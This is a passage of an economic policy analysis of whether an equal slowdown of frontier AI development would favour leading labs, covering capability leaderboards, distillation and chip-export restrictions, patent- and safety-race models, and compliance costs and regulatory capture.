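The leading American companies have overtaken one another repeatedly. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 has 150 points. The highest-scoring public models at various dates were these:

| Date | Model and score | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4, 126 | OpenAI |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130 | Anthropic |
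| August 2025 | GPT-5, 150 | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153 | Google |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154 | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 157 | Google |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159 | OpenAI |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 169 | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Early November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 174 | Anthropic |

The scores up to April come from two Epoch AI datasets, the October scores from Mantell and Stewart, and the last from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

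Some of these changes may be noise, because the margins of error are several points wide. Epoch AI's two datasets also differ on who led in December 2025, with the older one still showing Google ahead by about 2 points. The table also omits models that companies had not released publicly. In April, when OpenAI had the best public score, Anthropic was already offering Mythos Preview to selected partners, and that model scored higher than GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

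Even so, leadership changed hands about five times between August 2025 and November 2026. A follower among these three companies seems to have a far higher chance of overtaking than the follower in the earlier example, whose chance was 30 percent within three years, so a rule that reduced that chance could suppress more competition. Anthropic would have been ahead if the rule had begun in November 2026, and OpenAI if it had begun in April, at least in public.

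Other companies have come close. Grok 4, from Musk's xAI, was level with OpenAI's best model in July 2025. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155 in April 2026, about 4 points below the top score.

Spillover probably explains little of the change in rank among the top three companies. A company that is 2 or 3 points behind has little to copy, and it can't take first place by copying. The three mostly pass one another by finishing a better model sooner, so whether a slowdown is fair to them depends chiefly on how evenly it limits research. For Chinese and open-weight developers, and for new companies with little compute, fairness depends much more on whether the spillover channels stay open.

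### Whether the channels are closing

The best evidence that distillation has become harder is from November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month and missed the date. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on what they described as American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Epoch AI's estimates of the lag date from October or earlier, so they can't yet show the delay's effect.

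Followers are losing access to chips as well. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences meant to restrict Chinese companies' use of large numbers of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to the same story. Losing that computing would hurt its own research more than its copying. The rule also makes the delay at Z.ai harder to interpret, since it could push GLM-5.5 into 2027 whatever happens to distillation.

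Leaders can also close a channel unintentionally by keeping their best models private. If the leader's public model in the example is 2 units below its internal one, and the follower can copy only the public one, the gap settles at 8 units instead of 6. Anthropic's current pause on releasing new frontier models has this effect for as long as its internal research continues. The company paused for safety reasons, but followers lose the same material they would if it had paused to protect its lead.

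Other evidence suggests the channels remain open. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They describe increasingly sophisticated ways to train on the output of American models. Safeguards and evasion may both be improving, and nobody outside the companies can easily tell whether the safeguards are keeping up. Chips still get through too. Stewart cites trade data suggesting smugglers moved about $3 billion worth to China through Malaysia.

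In July, The Decoder connected Kimi K3's weak cybersecurity results with an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models. Distillation could explain the results, because closed models refuse many requests for help with hacking, and a model trained on their answers would see few good examples. But Moonshot might also have cared less about hacking than about programming and conversation, so the results are only weak evidence for the accusation.

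Followers can keep building on models already released because, as AISI points out, a developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights. A new company can start from GLM-5.3 whatever happens to distillation or exports. Followers may also do more of their own research when copying gets harder. While GLM-5.5 was late, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three or four times as large. That is the company's own account, and a single model doesn't establish that restrictions spur invention.

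On balance, the evidence suggests that distillation and access to chips became harder for Chinese developers in late 2026, but publication, hiring and open-weight models still give followers substantial means to catch up. Nobody has good figures for theft because those who succeed have no reason to disclose it.

Followers are most at risk when a slowdown and a crackdown on copying arrive together. Anthropic has argued for both. In *2028* (May 2026), the company urged policymakers to tighten export controls and disrupt distillation, and thought this might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. In the two-firm example, halving spillover alone raises the follower's lag from 6 months to 12, and also halving the follower's own research raises it to 16. The example's inputs are invented, so the match with Anthropic's range is a coincidence, but the example shows that a lead of that size does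 not require a complete blockade.

Anthropic wants that lead for democracies, and the measures it proposes are directed at China. Safeguards against distillation are harder to limit to one country. A company that hides its model's reasoning or blocks accounts that ask too many systematic questions makes copying harder for American start-ups too. If Congress passed a speed limit that applied equally to every developer while the leaders were tightening access to their models, the followers could still end up more months behind.

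## What race models predict about effort by leaders and followers

A rule can limit two firms equally and still change how hard each tries. Suppose the rule in the two-firm example halves the speed that any given effort produces. If the follower then becomes discouraged and cuts its effort by a fifth, it gains 0.4 units a month while the leader gains 0.5. After a year the gap has grown from 6 units to 7.2, and the follower needs 18 months to cover it, instead of the 12 it would need if neither firm's effort had changed. The neutral case assumes that both firms' effort stays the same.

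Economists have modelled effort in races since about 1980, mostly races for patents, and several have recently adapted the models to AI. The patent-race papers discussed here do not consider a law that slows every racer, so any conclusions about such a law are inferences from them.

### What a slowdown does to the stakes

Halving every firm's speed doubles the time to every milestone. Suppose the firms are racing for a single prize *V*, which the winner would collect after *T* months at full speed, and they discount future money at a rate *r* a month. The prize is worth V · e^(−rT) today at full speed and V · e^(−2rT) at half speed. Doubling the discount rate without slowing the firms would reduce the prize's value by the same amount.

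A slowdown makes a final prize less attractive. It makes a temporary lead more attractive, because at half speed a firm earns profits from a lead of a given size for twice as many months. Models that include only one of these effects can give opposite predictions about whether firms would try harder.

A slowdown also affects costs and what rivals know. A developer under a compute cap may spend less on research chips, but its monthly staff costs stay the same, so each unit of progress takes more months of salaries. If rivals take three months to find out what a developer has achieved, a cap that halves its pace also halves the progress it can make before they find out.

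### Who has more to gain from winning

Gilbert and Newbery (1982) studied a monopolist that can spend money to patent a new product before a challenger does. Suppose the monopolist earns $10 billion without competition. If the challenger gets the patent, competition will lower prices, leaving the monopolist with $4 billion and the challenger with $3 billion. The monopolist would therefore pay up to $6 billion to keep the challenger out, while the challenger would pay at most $3 billion to get in. If the higher spender is certain to win, the monopolist patents the product first and keeps its monopoly.

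An equal slowdown would change both sums in the same proportion if the two companies discount the future equally. The incumbent would still outbid the challenger, so by this reasoning its chance of winning would not change.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the result assumes nobody can sell a patent after winning it. If firms can trade patents, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race. In AI, a follower could similarly develop a better method and sell it, or itself, to the leader. The leader could then keep its market without having done the best research, unless antitrust authorities stopped the deal.

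The result also depends on the higher spender being certain to win. Reinganum (1984) found in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* that when success is uncertain, the incumbent instead invests less than the challenger and patents the innovation less than half the time. The incumbent has less reason to hurry because innovating ends its existing profits. If it earns $100 million a month until someone's success makes its product worthless, finishing a month sooner costs it $100 million, while the challenger has no such profits to lose.

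If success would take about 12 months, the incumbent has $1.2 billion of existing profits left to collect. At half speed it has $2.4 billion, which gives it even less reason to hurry. A slowdown would then probably favour the challenger, though Reinganum does not draw that conclusion. The argument fits a company whose product would keep selling for years better than it fits an AI developer whose newest model will lose most of its value within months anyway.

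### When a follower gives up

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, ask when a small lead is enough to end a race. They assume that both firms would lose money if they both stayed in until the end, so one has to quit. If the leader can always remain the favourite, the follower knows it will be the one to quit and does so immediately, however small the lead and even if its chance of making the discovery is almost as good as the leader's. A follower that might become the favourite keeps competing.

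In one of their models, a follower can catch up because each firm learns what its rival did in a period only after that period ends. In each period, a firm can rest, walk one step or sprint two. Sprinting costs more than twice as much as walking. The first firm to reach the finish wins the prize. If both reach it in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss decides if they have gone equally far.

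Suppose the prize is $10 billion, a walk costs $0.5 billion and a sprint costs $2 billion. The leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two. If the leader were sure to walk, the follower would sprint and tie. If the leader were sure to sprint, the follower would quit, and the leader would have wasted money by sprinting. So both have to be unpredictable:

- The leader walks with a probability of 40 percent. A sprint by the follower then earns 40 percent of $5 billion on average, which exactly covers its cost.
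- The follower sprints with a probability of 30 percent and otherwise quits. The leader then expects $8 billion whether it walks or sprints.

The follower wins only if it sprints, the leader walks and the follower wins the coin toss. The probability that all three happen is 6 percent. If the follower were two or more steps behind, it would quit at once and the leader would walk to the finish.

Suppose that a period is three months and that a rule halves both the progress and the research costs of each period. A walk now covers half a step, and a sprint covers one. The follower is still one step behind, but that gap now equals two walks, so it quits. The leader's chance of winning rises from 94 percent to 100 percent, even though the rule treats both firms identically. Fudenberg and colleagues did not study such a rule, but they shortened the time that firms can hide their progress, which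 has the same effect in their model. As that time approaches zero, the follower quits however little it is behind.

Transparency can therefore also discourage followers. Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators in every company would let competitors learn of each other's progress sooner, unless the evaluators kept their findings confidential.

The model above has no luck in it. In another version, research has two stages, and a follower that is lucky in the first can jump ahead. When both firms have reached the second stage, staying in the race is worth

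W = (θV − c)/(r + 2θ)

to each of them, where *θ* is a firm's chance of success each month and *c* is its monthly cost. With a prize of $10 billion, a 5 percent chance, a cost of $200 million and a discount rate of 1 percent a month, this comes to $2.7 billion. If a rule halves both the chance and the cost, it falls only to $2.5 billion. If the rule halves the chance but leaves the cost unchanged, it falls to $0.8 billion. A follower that had to raise another $1 billion to stay in would then quit, while a leader that had already paid for its data centres would continue. Whether an equal slowdown drives out followers may thus depend heavily on how far their costs fall with their speed.

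An equal delay can favour the firm with cheaper capital. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner depends on how much each player values the prize, how efficiently it makes progress and how heavily it discounts the future. Suppose the leader discounts at 0.5 percent a month and the follower, whose investors want a higher return, at 1.5 percent. A $10 billion prize in 24 months is worth $8.9 billion to the leader and $7.0 billion to the follower. If a slowdown postpones the prize to 48 months, those values fall to $7.9 billion and $4.9 billion. The leader then values the prize 61 percent more than the follower does, up from 27 percent. The firm with cheaper capital need not be the leader, since a follower may belong to a rich parent company.

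### Does the leader or the follower try harder?

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race in which two firms adjust their efforts as it unfolds. The leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows. Small leads therefore tend to grow, though luck can still reverse them.

In this model, effort depends on the gap between the firms measured in steps, not months. A slowdown that preserves the capability gap would therefore leave the pattern of effort mostly unchanged, apart from the effect of discounting. If research slows but spillover continues, the gap shrinks, as it did from 6 units to 3 in the two-firm example. A smaller gap should make both firms try harder and reduce the leader's chance of staying ahead.

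Experiments with volunteers support this only in part. Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002) tested the 1987 model and found that leaders invested no more than followers who were close behind. The race also did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Kassab and Xie's *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025) tested a version of Fudenberg and colleagues' step-by-step race in which each player also learns from the other's research. Tied players invested the most, followed by leaders and then followers. Players who started behind also won less often.

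In that experiment, players gained from spillover only in rounds when both invested, and those who gained from it invested more in the next round. If companies behave the same way, cutting followers off from the leader's research could also discourage them from doing their own. Paid volunteers choosing among three levels of investment only roughly resemble a company with investors and thousands of employees, so the experiments are better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size.

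### Close rivals and month-by-month profits

In the patent-race models, companies compete for one prize at the end. In the step-by-step models of Aghion and co-authors (2005), companies earn profits throughout, and each innovation moves a company one step ahead of its rival or brings it level. Two companies with equally good products cut into each other's profits, so each works hard to get ahead. A company that is behind has less reason to catch up if it will face fierce competition once it does. Using data on British companies, Aghion and co-authors found that as competition increased, innovation first rose and then fell.

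A later laboratory experiment by Aghion and co-authors (2018), which Kassab and Xie describe, also found that stronger competition increased research by companies that were level with their rivals and decreased it by those that were behind.

An equal slowdown could make close rivals try harder, because each lead would bring in extra profit for longer. The company behind would also have more to gain from catching up. A binding cap on research compute would limit how much each could buy, but both could still spend more on staff, data and better algorithms. The leader's chance of winning could then rise or fall, depending on which company uses those unrestricted inputs better.

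Acemoglu and Akcigit (2012) used a step-by-step model to study how much a government should protect leaders from copying. They concluded that companies far ahead should get more protection than those slightly ahead. This encourages companies with small leads too, because a bigger lead would bring them more protection.

If a rule halves the speed of research but copying continues at its old speed, followers copy twice as much for every unit of progress the leader makes, which in effect weakens the leader's protection. By this logic, the leader would try less hard and be more likely to be overtaken. A crackdown on distillation during the slowdown would reverse the effect. But Acemoglu and Akcigit wanted policies that improve welfare through innovation and growth, so their case for protecting leaders does not carry over directly to a rule meant to slow progress.

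### AI race models about safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents the model that later work on AI races cites most often. Each team chooses its level of safety once, and more safety lowers its score. The team with the highest score wins, and the probability that it then causes a disaster depends on its level of safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model so that a losing team can still get something if there is no disaster.

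Suppose full safety lowers a firm's score by 1 point, the leader's capability is 0.3 points above the follower's, and both know this. If losing is worth nothing, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.3, because above that the follower could win by abandoning its precautions. At that level, the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If losing is worth half as much as winning, the follower has less reason to take risks, and the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6.

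The model does not include time, but the effect of a slowdown should depend on whether it changes the gap. If the gap stays at 0.3 points, the leader is as careful as before. If spillover shrinks it to 0.15, the chance of disaster rises to 85 percent when losing is worth nothing. A rule that helped followers catch up would increase competition but also make the leader less careful.

*To regulate or not* (2019), by Han and colleagues, lets each firm choose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes the same game but adds a chance that customers discover a firm is unsafe and reject its product. Suppose unsafe development is *u* times as fast, only the final prize matters, and a disaster harms only the firm that causes it. Two safe firms then do better than two unsafe ones if the risk of disaster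 is above 1 − 1/u. But an unsafe firm always beats a safe one, so when firms copy whichever strategy does best, safe development tends to prevail only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3u).

If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, these limits are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, enforcing safety rules helps, because firms would all be better off developing safely but tend not to do so on their own. Below 33 percent, the same rules would hold back innovation worth the risk. A rule that halves both the safe and the unsafe speed leaves their ratio, *u*, at 1.5, so it does not make safe development more attractive. A cap at the safe speed would make it more attractive, because cutting corners would no longer save time.

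Recent experiments used similar games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and they also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. Followers in the patent races gave up instead, but they had to pay for extra effort at once. In the game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes, unsafe development earns more in every round, and the downside comes later as accumulated risk. A real developer that falls behind might both spend less and take more risks.

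In that game, a safe firm gains 1 unit a round and an unsafe one gains 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Suppose a firm is 1 unit behind after the fifth round and develops unsafely while its rival stays safe. It needs three more rounds to get ahead, and the chance that the race lasts that long is 51 percent. If a rule halved both firms' speeds, the follower would need five more rounds, and the chance would fall to 33 percent. So if the rule does not postpone the end of the race, an equal slowdown protects the leader even against a follower that develops unsafely.

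Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study when to deploy a risky technology. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes their model as one in which a player can learn more by waiting. If a slowdown delayed both players while they kept learning, whichever finished first would presumably have a safer technology to deploy. The slowdown would not necessarily make either player more likely to finish first.

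*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, adding firms increases both speed and risk. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect reaching artificial general intelligence to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

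Bueno de Mesquita adds in the same article that firms may support industry-wide rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. That would explain why Altman and Musk welcomed a slowdown even though Anthropic was ahead. In the model, when there are few firms, giving each one more resources can make the race safer, because some of the extra goes to safety. A law that reduced each firm's total compute could therefore slow the race but make its outcome more dangerous. A cap on research compute alone would avoid this problem if the developer could move the chips to safety work.

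### AI race models about speed

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a rule that makes every lab devote the same share of its compute to capability research. Without the rule, each of three labs devotes 50 percent, because finishing a month earlier improves its chance of winning and it ignores most of the risk it creates for the others. With the rule, no lab gains an advantage by hurrying, so the labs as a group would choose 0.06 percent. The period of rapid progress in the model would then last 69 months instead of 18. These figures depend on an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, which is far higher than most estimates.

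The rule leaves each lab's chance of winning at one third, but Gan gives all three the same starting position, so this does not show what happens to a leader. Gan's formula for the contest can still be applied to the two-firm example. An extra unit of capability saves a firm one month at full speed and raises its chance of winning by about 1.8 percentage points, compared with two months and about 3 points at half speed. Both firms would therefore have more reason at half speed to look for progress that the cap does not restrict, such as a better algorithm.

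Gan also compares a common rule with two weaker measures. If one lab alone cuts research to 0.06 percent of its compute, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the industry gets 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. If every lab must instead raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs take chips away from customers and increase research to 75 percent, so the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 percent. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed.

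Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two firms would slow down without any law. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from zero to a maximum. Safety improves at a steady pace, slower than that maximum, and both firms risk losing everything whenever the more capable firm exceeds the safe level. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader slows down on its own. If it is in between, either can happen.

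When the leader does slow down, the follower keeps racing until it catches up, and then both advance only as fast as safety progresses. A leader that slows down voluntarily therefore loses its whole lead. If it expects this, it might well prefer a law that also slows the follower.

Fudenberg and Koh do not include a common speed limit, but one can be added to their model. Suppose safety improves at half the maximum speed, and the hazard is the same however far the leader is ahead of what is safe. In one of their numerical examples, a firm's own capability affects its profit twice as strongly as its rival's does. With those values, both firms race if the hazard is below 0.5, and the leader is sure to slow down if it is above 1. A law that cuts the maximum speed by a quarter lowers these thresholds to 0.25 and 0.5, because firms then gain less by racing.

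At a hazard of 0.9, either outcome was possible before the law. Under the law, the leader slows down and the follower catches up. If the law instead cuts the maximum speed to the pace of safety or below, neither firm can advance faster than safety does, so the leader has no reason to wait and the follower never catches up. In this model, an equal limit can end the leader's lead if it is mild but preserve it permanently if it is strict.

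Fudenberg and Koh find that voluntary pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models, because a firm that breaks its word can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In an older model by Fudenberg and colleagues, the same secrecy kept followers in the race. Requiring companies to disclose their progress could therefore help sustain a slowdown but discourage the companies behind. Armstrong and co-authors also found that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities.

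*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers two countries that can either pause completely or race, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the countries know how much capability superintelligence requires, a frontrunner confident of winning may choose to race. Uncertainty about that threshold makes racing less attractive, because neither country can be sure of winning.

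The AI models differ in what the players can choose, and few of them include a common limit on speed:

| Model | What each player chooses | Common limit on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and co-authors | How careful to be, once | None |
| *To regulate or not* | Safe or unsafe development, repeatedly | None |
| Stafford and co-authors | When to use a risky technology | None |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How to divide resources between speed and safety, once | Only indirectly, by limiting resources |
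| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Pause or race | A complete pause, if both choose it |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Speed, at any time | None by law, but firms may slow down together |
| Gan | Share of compute for research, once | Yes, for labs that start level |

None of these models directly shows whether a legal limit would help the leader. Gan's model of a legal limit has no leader, and Fudenberg and Koh's model, which does have one, has no legal limit.

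### Which assumptions fit AI development

The models in which followers give up at once fit the leading American companies poorly. In these models, a follower does so only if it can never become the favourite, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep overtaking one another. They look more like the close rivals in the step-by-step models. An equal slowdown would probably not make any of them give up, and might make them compete harder for staff and algorithms.

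Discouragement is a more serious risk for companies further back. Keeping pace also takes fewer resources than the winner-take-all models imply. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates that a follower six months behind, with nothing to copy, needs only half of the leader's compute to keep pace. That should help a follower with moderate resources stay in the race, but not a start-up whose investors expected returns within three years and learned that a slowdown had extended the wait to six.

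It is harder to judge what kind of prize developers are competing for. They earn money from each AI model within months of its release, as in the step-by-step models. But if recursive self-improvement lets one company pull permanently ahead, the race has something like a finishing line, and the patent-race models become more relevant. Companies may also disagree about which kind of race they are in. A company that expects a finishing line would see a slowdown mainly as a delay to the prize, while one that expects steady competition would expect a slowdown to make each lead more profitable.

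Uncertainty about research probably keeps followers trying. Nobody knows which training run will succeed, and a company can hide a breakthrough until release. A proportional slowdown would leave most of that uncertainty, but if it came with close monitoring that competitors could see, breakthroughs would be harder to hide.

Most of these models assume that a firm can freely increase or reduce its effort. A binding cap limits how much research compute each firm can use, which removes part of the difference in effort between leader and follower. An equal cap restrains a leader that would otherwise do more, but it doesn't prevent a discouraged follower from doing less than the cap allows or leaving the race.

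## Compliance costs, licences and the entry of new firms

A company can also stop developing frontier AI, or never start, because complying with the rules costs too much. Karpf made this kind of objection to Amodei's plan. Such costs can favour large developers even if the limit on speed applies equally to all of them.

### Fixed and proportional costs

Suppose the leader earns $20 billion a year and spends $10 billion of that on research compute, while the follower earns $300 million and spends $200 million. The table compares a fixed bill for tests and audits with a charge of 1 percent of research compute spending.

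| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $300 million |
| Fixed bill | $30 million (0.15% of revenue) | $30 million (10% of revenue) |
| Proportional charge | $100 million (0.5% of revenue) | $2 million (0.7% of revenue) |

If both firms pay the fixed bill by cutting research compute, the follower loses 15 percent of that compute and, by the square-root rule, about 8 percent of its speed. The leader loses less than 0.2 percent of its speed. If each firm previously gained 1 unit a month, a 6-unit gap grows to about 6.9 units in a year. The proportional charge slows both firms by half a percent, so it works like a very mild equal slowdown.

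Measuring compliance costs as a share of revenue can overstate the burden on a start-up. A start-up with no revenue that has raised $3 billion can pay a $30 million bill with 1 percent of that capital. Compliance costs matter most to companies that are barely worth starting. If investors expect a new lab to return $20 million more than it costs, a $30 million bill stops them from funding it, but the same bill makes little difference if they expect it to return $2 billion more than it costs.

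Newcomers may also pay more because they have to set up everything for the first time. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* reports that California expected businesses that process personal data to pay 15 to 30 percent as much for later risk assessments as for those in the first year. If AI audits followed that pattern, an established developer in the example would pay $4.5 million to $9 million a year, while a newcomer would pay $30 million in its first year.

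If developers progress at half the speed, a fixed annual compliance bill, like salaries, costs them twice as much per unit of progress. A charge for each new model would not have this effect if developers also released half as many models.

### Why an industry might seek regulation

The economic theory behind the capture charge goes back to Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argues that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and shape it for their own benefit. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to try to control the entry of new rivals. It would usually prefer this to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of the money.

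He points out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also notes that the number of licensed interstate trucking companies in operation fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, even though they were carrying far more freight.

Stigler did not think every industry could do this. An industry has to be able to organise and pay for a political campaign, which is easier if it consists of a few large firms. It also helps if the people who bear the cost are too scattered to resist. And the government has to be able to keep newcomers out. He thought a single state, for example, could not usefully license an occupation with a national market, because employers would recruit elsewhere.

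Frontier AI developers are few and rich, so they can organise. But they sell to large businesses, which would notice higher prices, and they face open opposition from investors and rival technology companies. An American licence also cannot stop anyone from downloading a Chinese model. On Stigler's account, the leading developers could easily ask for a protective rule, but they would struggle to get it and it would be hard to enforce.

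George Stigler found that small firms tend to get more from political decisions than their market share would give them. Under the American quotas for imported oil, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, and the largest 3.8 percent. Exemptions for small AI developers fit this pattern.

His statistical evidence was thin. He tested whether larger and more urban occupations had obtained licensing earlier, and admitted that the results were "not robust", because more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. According to ProMarket, an online magazine, the United States abolished much of the regulation he had in mind, including in trucking and airlines, during the 1970s and early 1980s. This suggests that an industry's influence over its regulator does not always last.

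### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983) explain in *Raising Rivals' Costs* how a company can profit from a rule that also costs it money. If the rule raises smaller competitors' costs, they sell less, and the largest company can raise its price or gain market share without first driving anyone out or selling at a loss. They mention that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while being "virtually costless to the predator". This is close to Karpf's complaint, because a developer that already does the required tests pays almost nothing extra when those tests become compulsory.

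In their model, one dominant firm sets the price and many small firms follow. The rule pays for the dominant firm if

ΔAC < ΔMC / (1 + ε/((1 − σ)εs)).

Here *ΔAC* is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, *ΔMC* is the rise in what it costs the small firms to supply one more unit, and *σ* is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1 percent, customers buy *ε* percent less (the elasticity of demand) and the small firms supply *εs* percent more.

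Suppose the leader has 60 percent of the market, *εs* is 2 and a rule raises the small firms' costs by $1 a unit. If customers hardly react to prices, with *ε* at 0.2, the leader profits from the rule as long as its own cost rises by less than 80 cents a unit. If customers can easily switch to something outside the rule, with *ε* at 5, the limit is 14 cents. Free open-weight models that the rule does not cover would therefore make this strategy much less attractive.

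An annual audit bill doesn't fit the formula well, because it doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer. It can still help the leader by pushing a rival out of the market. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, show that raising fixed costs to push a rival out can be profitable even if every firm's fixed costs rise by the same amount. The main condition is that profits per firm rise by more with each firm that leaves, which is true in most standard models of competition among a few firms.

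For example, suppose each of three firms earns $900 million a year before fixed costs of $600 million, so each keeps $300 million. With only two firms in the market, each would earn $1.6 billion before fixed costs. A rule that adds $300 million to everyone's fixed costs wipes out the profit of all three. Once one leaves, the other two keep $700 million each, more than twice as much as before the rule. But a rule that adds only $200 million drives nobody out and costs each firm $200 million.

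A firm that supports the rule must also be confident that a rival will leave the market first. In AI, a company with rich backers could more plausibly expect to outlast its rivals than one that only has the best model. The theory gives leading firms a possible motive, but whether they could act on it depends on how large the compliance costs are compared with what their rivals earn.

### Evidence from data protection

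The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on May 25, 2018. The law restricts what companies may do with personal data, and fines can reach 4 percent of a company's global revenue. In *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure*, Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker (2015) had modelled rules that require customers' consent. In their model, such rules impose costs on every firm, but they hurt small and new firms most and tend to benefit firms that offer a wide range of services. The harm to new firms is greatest where services are free, because a newcomer cannot lower its price to make up for the nuisance of asking for consent. AI developers that charge for their models could at least lower their prices to offset the burden that rules place on their customers.

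Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, measured how websites' use of outside vendors for advertising, audience measurement and similar services changed under the GDPR. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 leading websites during 2018, appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site used. In the week after enforcement began, the sites' use of vendors fell by 15 percent. Sites were more likely to drop small vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent. Google and Facebook gained most in relative terms.

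The increase did not depend on whether a site asked for consent, which suggests that the mechanism in Campbell and colleagues' model was not the main cause. Websites seem to have kept the vendors they found most useful or thought least likely to get them into legal trouble. A small vendor could therefore lose business even if it had paid to comply fully. AI developers might face the same problem if their customers became liable for using an unsafe model.

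The number of links between websites and vendors returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018. In a later version of the paper, Johnson and colleagues found that the rise in overall concentration had also disappeared by then, although it persisted among advertising vendors, the group that regulators examined most closely. One possible explanation is that websites stopped expecting enforcement, since regulators did not fine any of their vendors in 2018. If so, a strictly enforced law could have a more lasting effect.

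Johnson and colleagues also mention research on the GDPR, with mixed findings. Venture capital investment in European technology firms was lower after the law, which suggests less entry. Online publishers used fewer vendors but showed no sign of producing less content.

### Evidence from the cement industry

Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, studied American cement plants from 1980 to 1999. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required all heavily polluting plants to have operating permits, and anyone building a new plant also had to pay for a strict environmental certification. In the years studied, 15 new plants opened before the amendments and only four after them.

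Ryan used a model of how cement companies decide to enter, expand and leave to estimate their costs in each period. The average cost of entry rose by 22 percent, from $183 million to $223 million, while other costs did not change significantly. He then simulated a typical market with two existing companies and two potential entrants. The higher entry costs reduced the time that all four companies were active by 40 percent and raised prices by about 1.4 percent. The larger of the two existing companies earned $33 million, or 6 percent, more before the cost of its own permit. Industry estimates of that cost range from $5 million to $10 million, so the company probably gained from the law overall.

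The result is uncertain. The $33 million estimate has a standard error of $19 million, and industry sources put the cost of certifying a new plant at $5 million to $10 million, far less than the $41 million increase that Ryan estimated. His estimate may therefore also reflect other changes after 1990 that discouraged entry.

Ryan also simulated a market with no existing companies, where the higher entry costs reduced producers' total profit by about a quarter. A costly rule therefore helps companies that are already in the market when it takes effect and hurts those that still have to pay to enter.

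The cement industry is a good comparison for an AI rule that exempts existing models or developers, but not for a rule that applies to every new frontier model. A cement company can keep using an old plant for decades, but an AI model falls behind within months, so the leading developer would soon have to put its own new models through the same tests.

### What compliance costs in frontier AI

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is the most detailed estimate of compliance costs for large models, though it is old and covers a draft of the law. It assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for three months to evaluate a model trained with 10^24 operations, and somewhat longer for larger models. It put the cost of documentation and quality management at €360,000 for a model of any size.

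| Training compute (operations) | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Compliance as a share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

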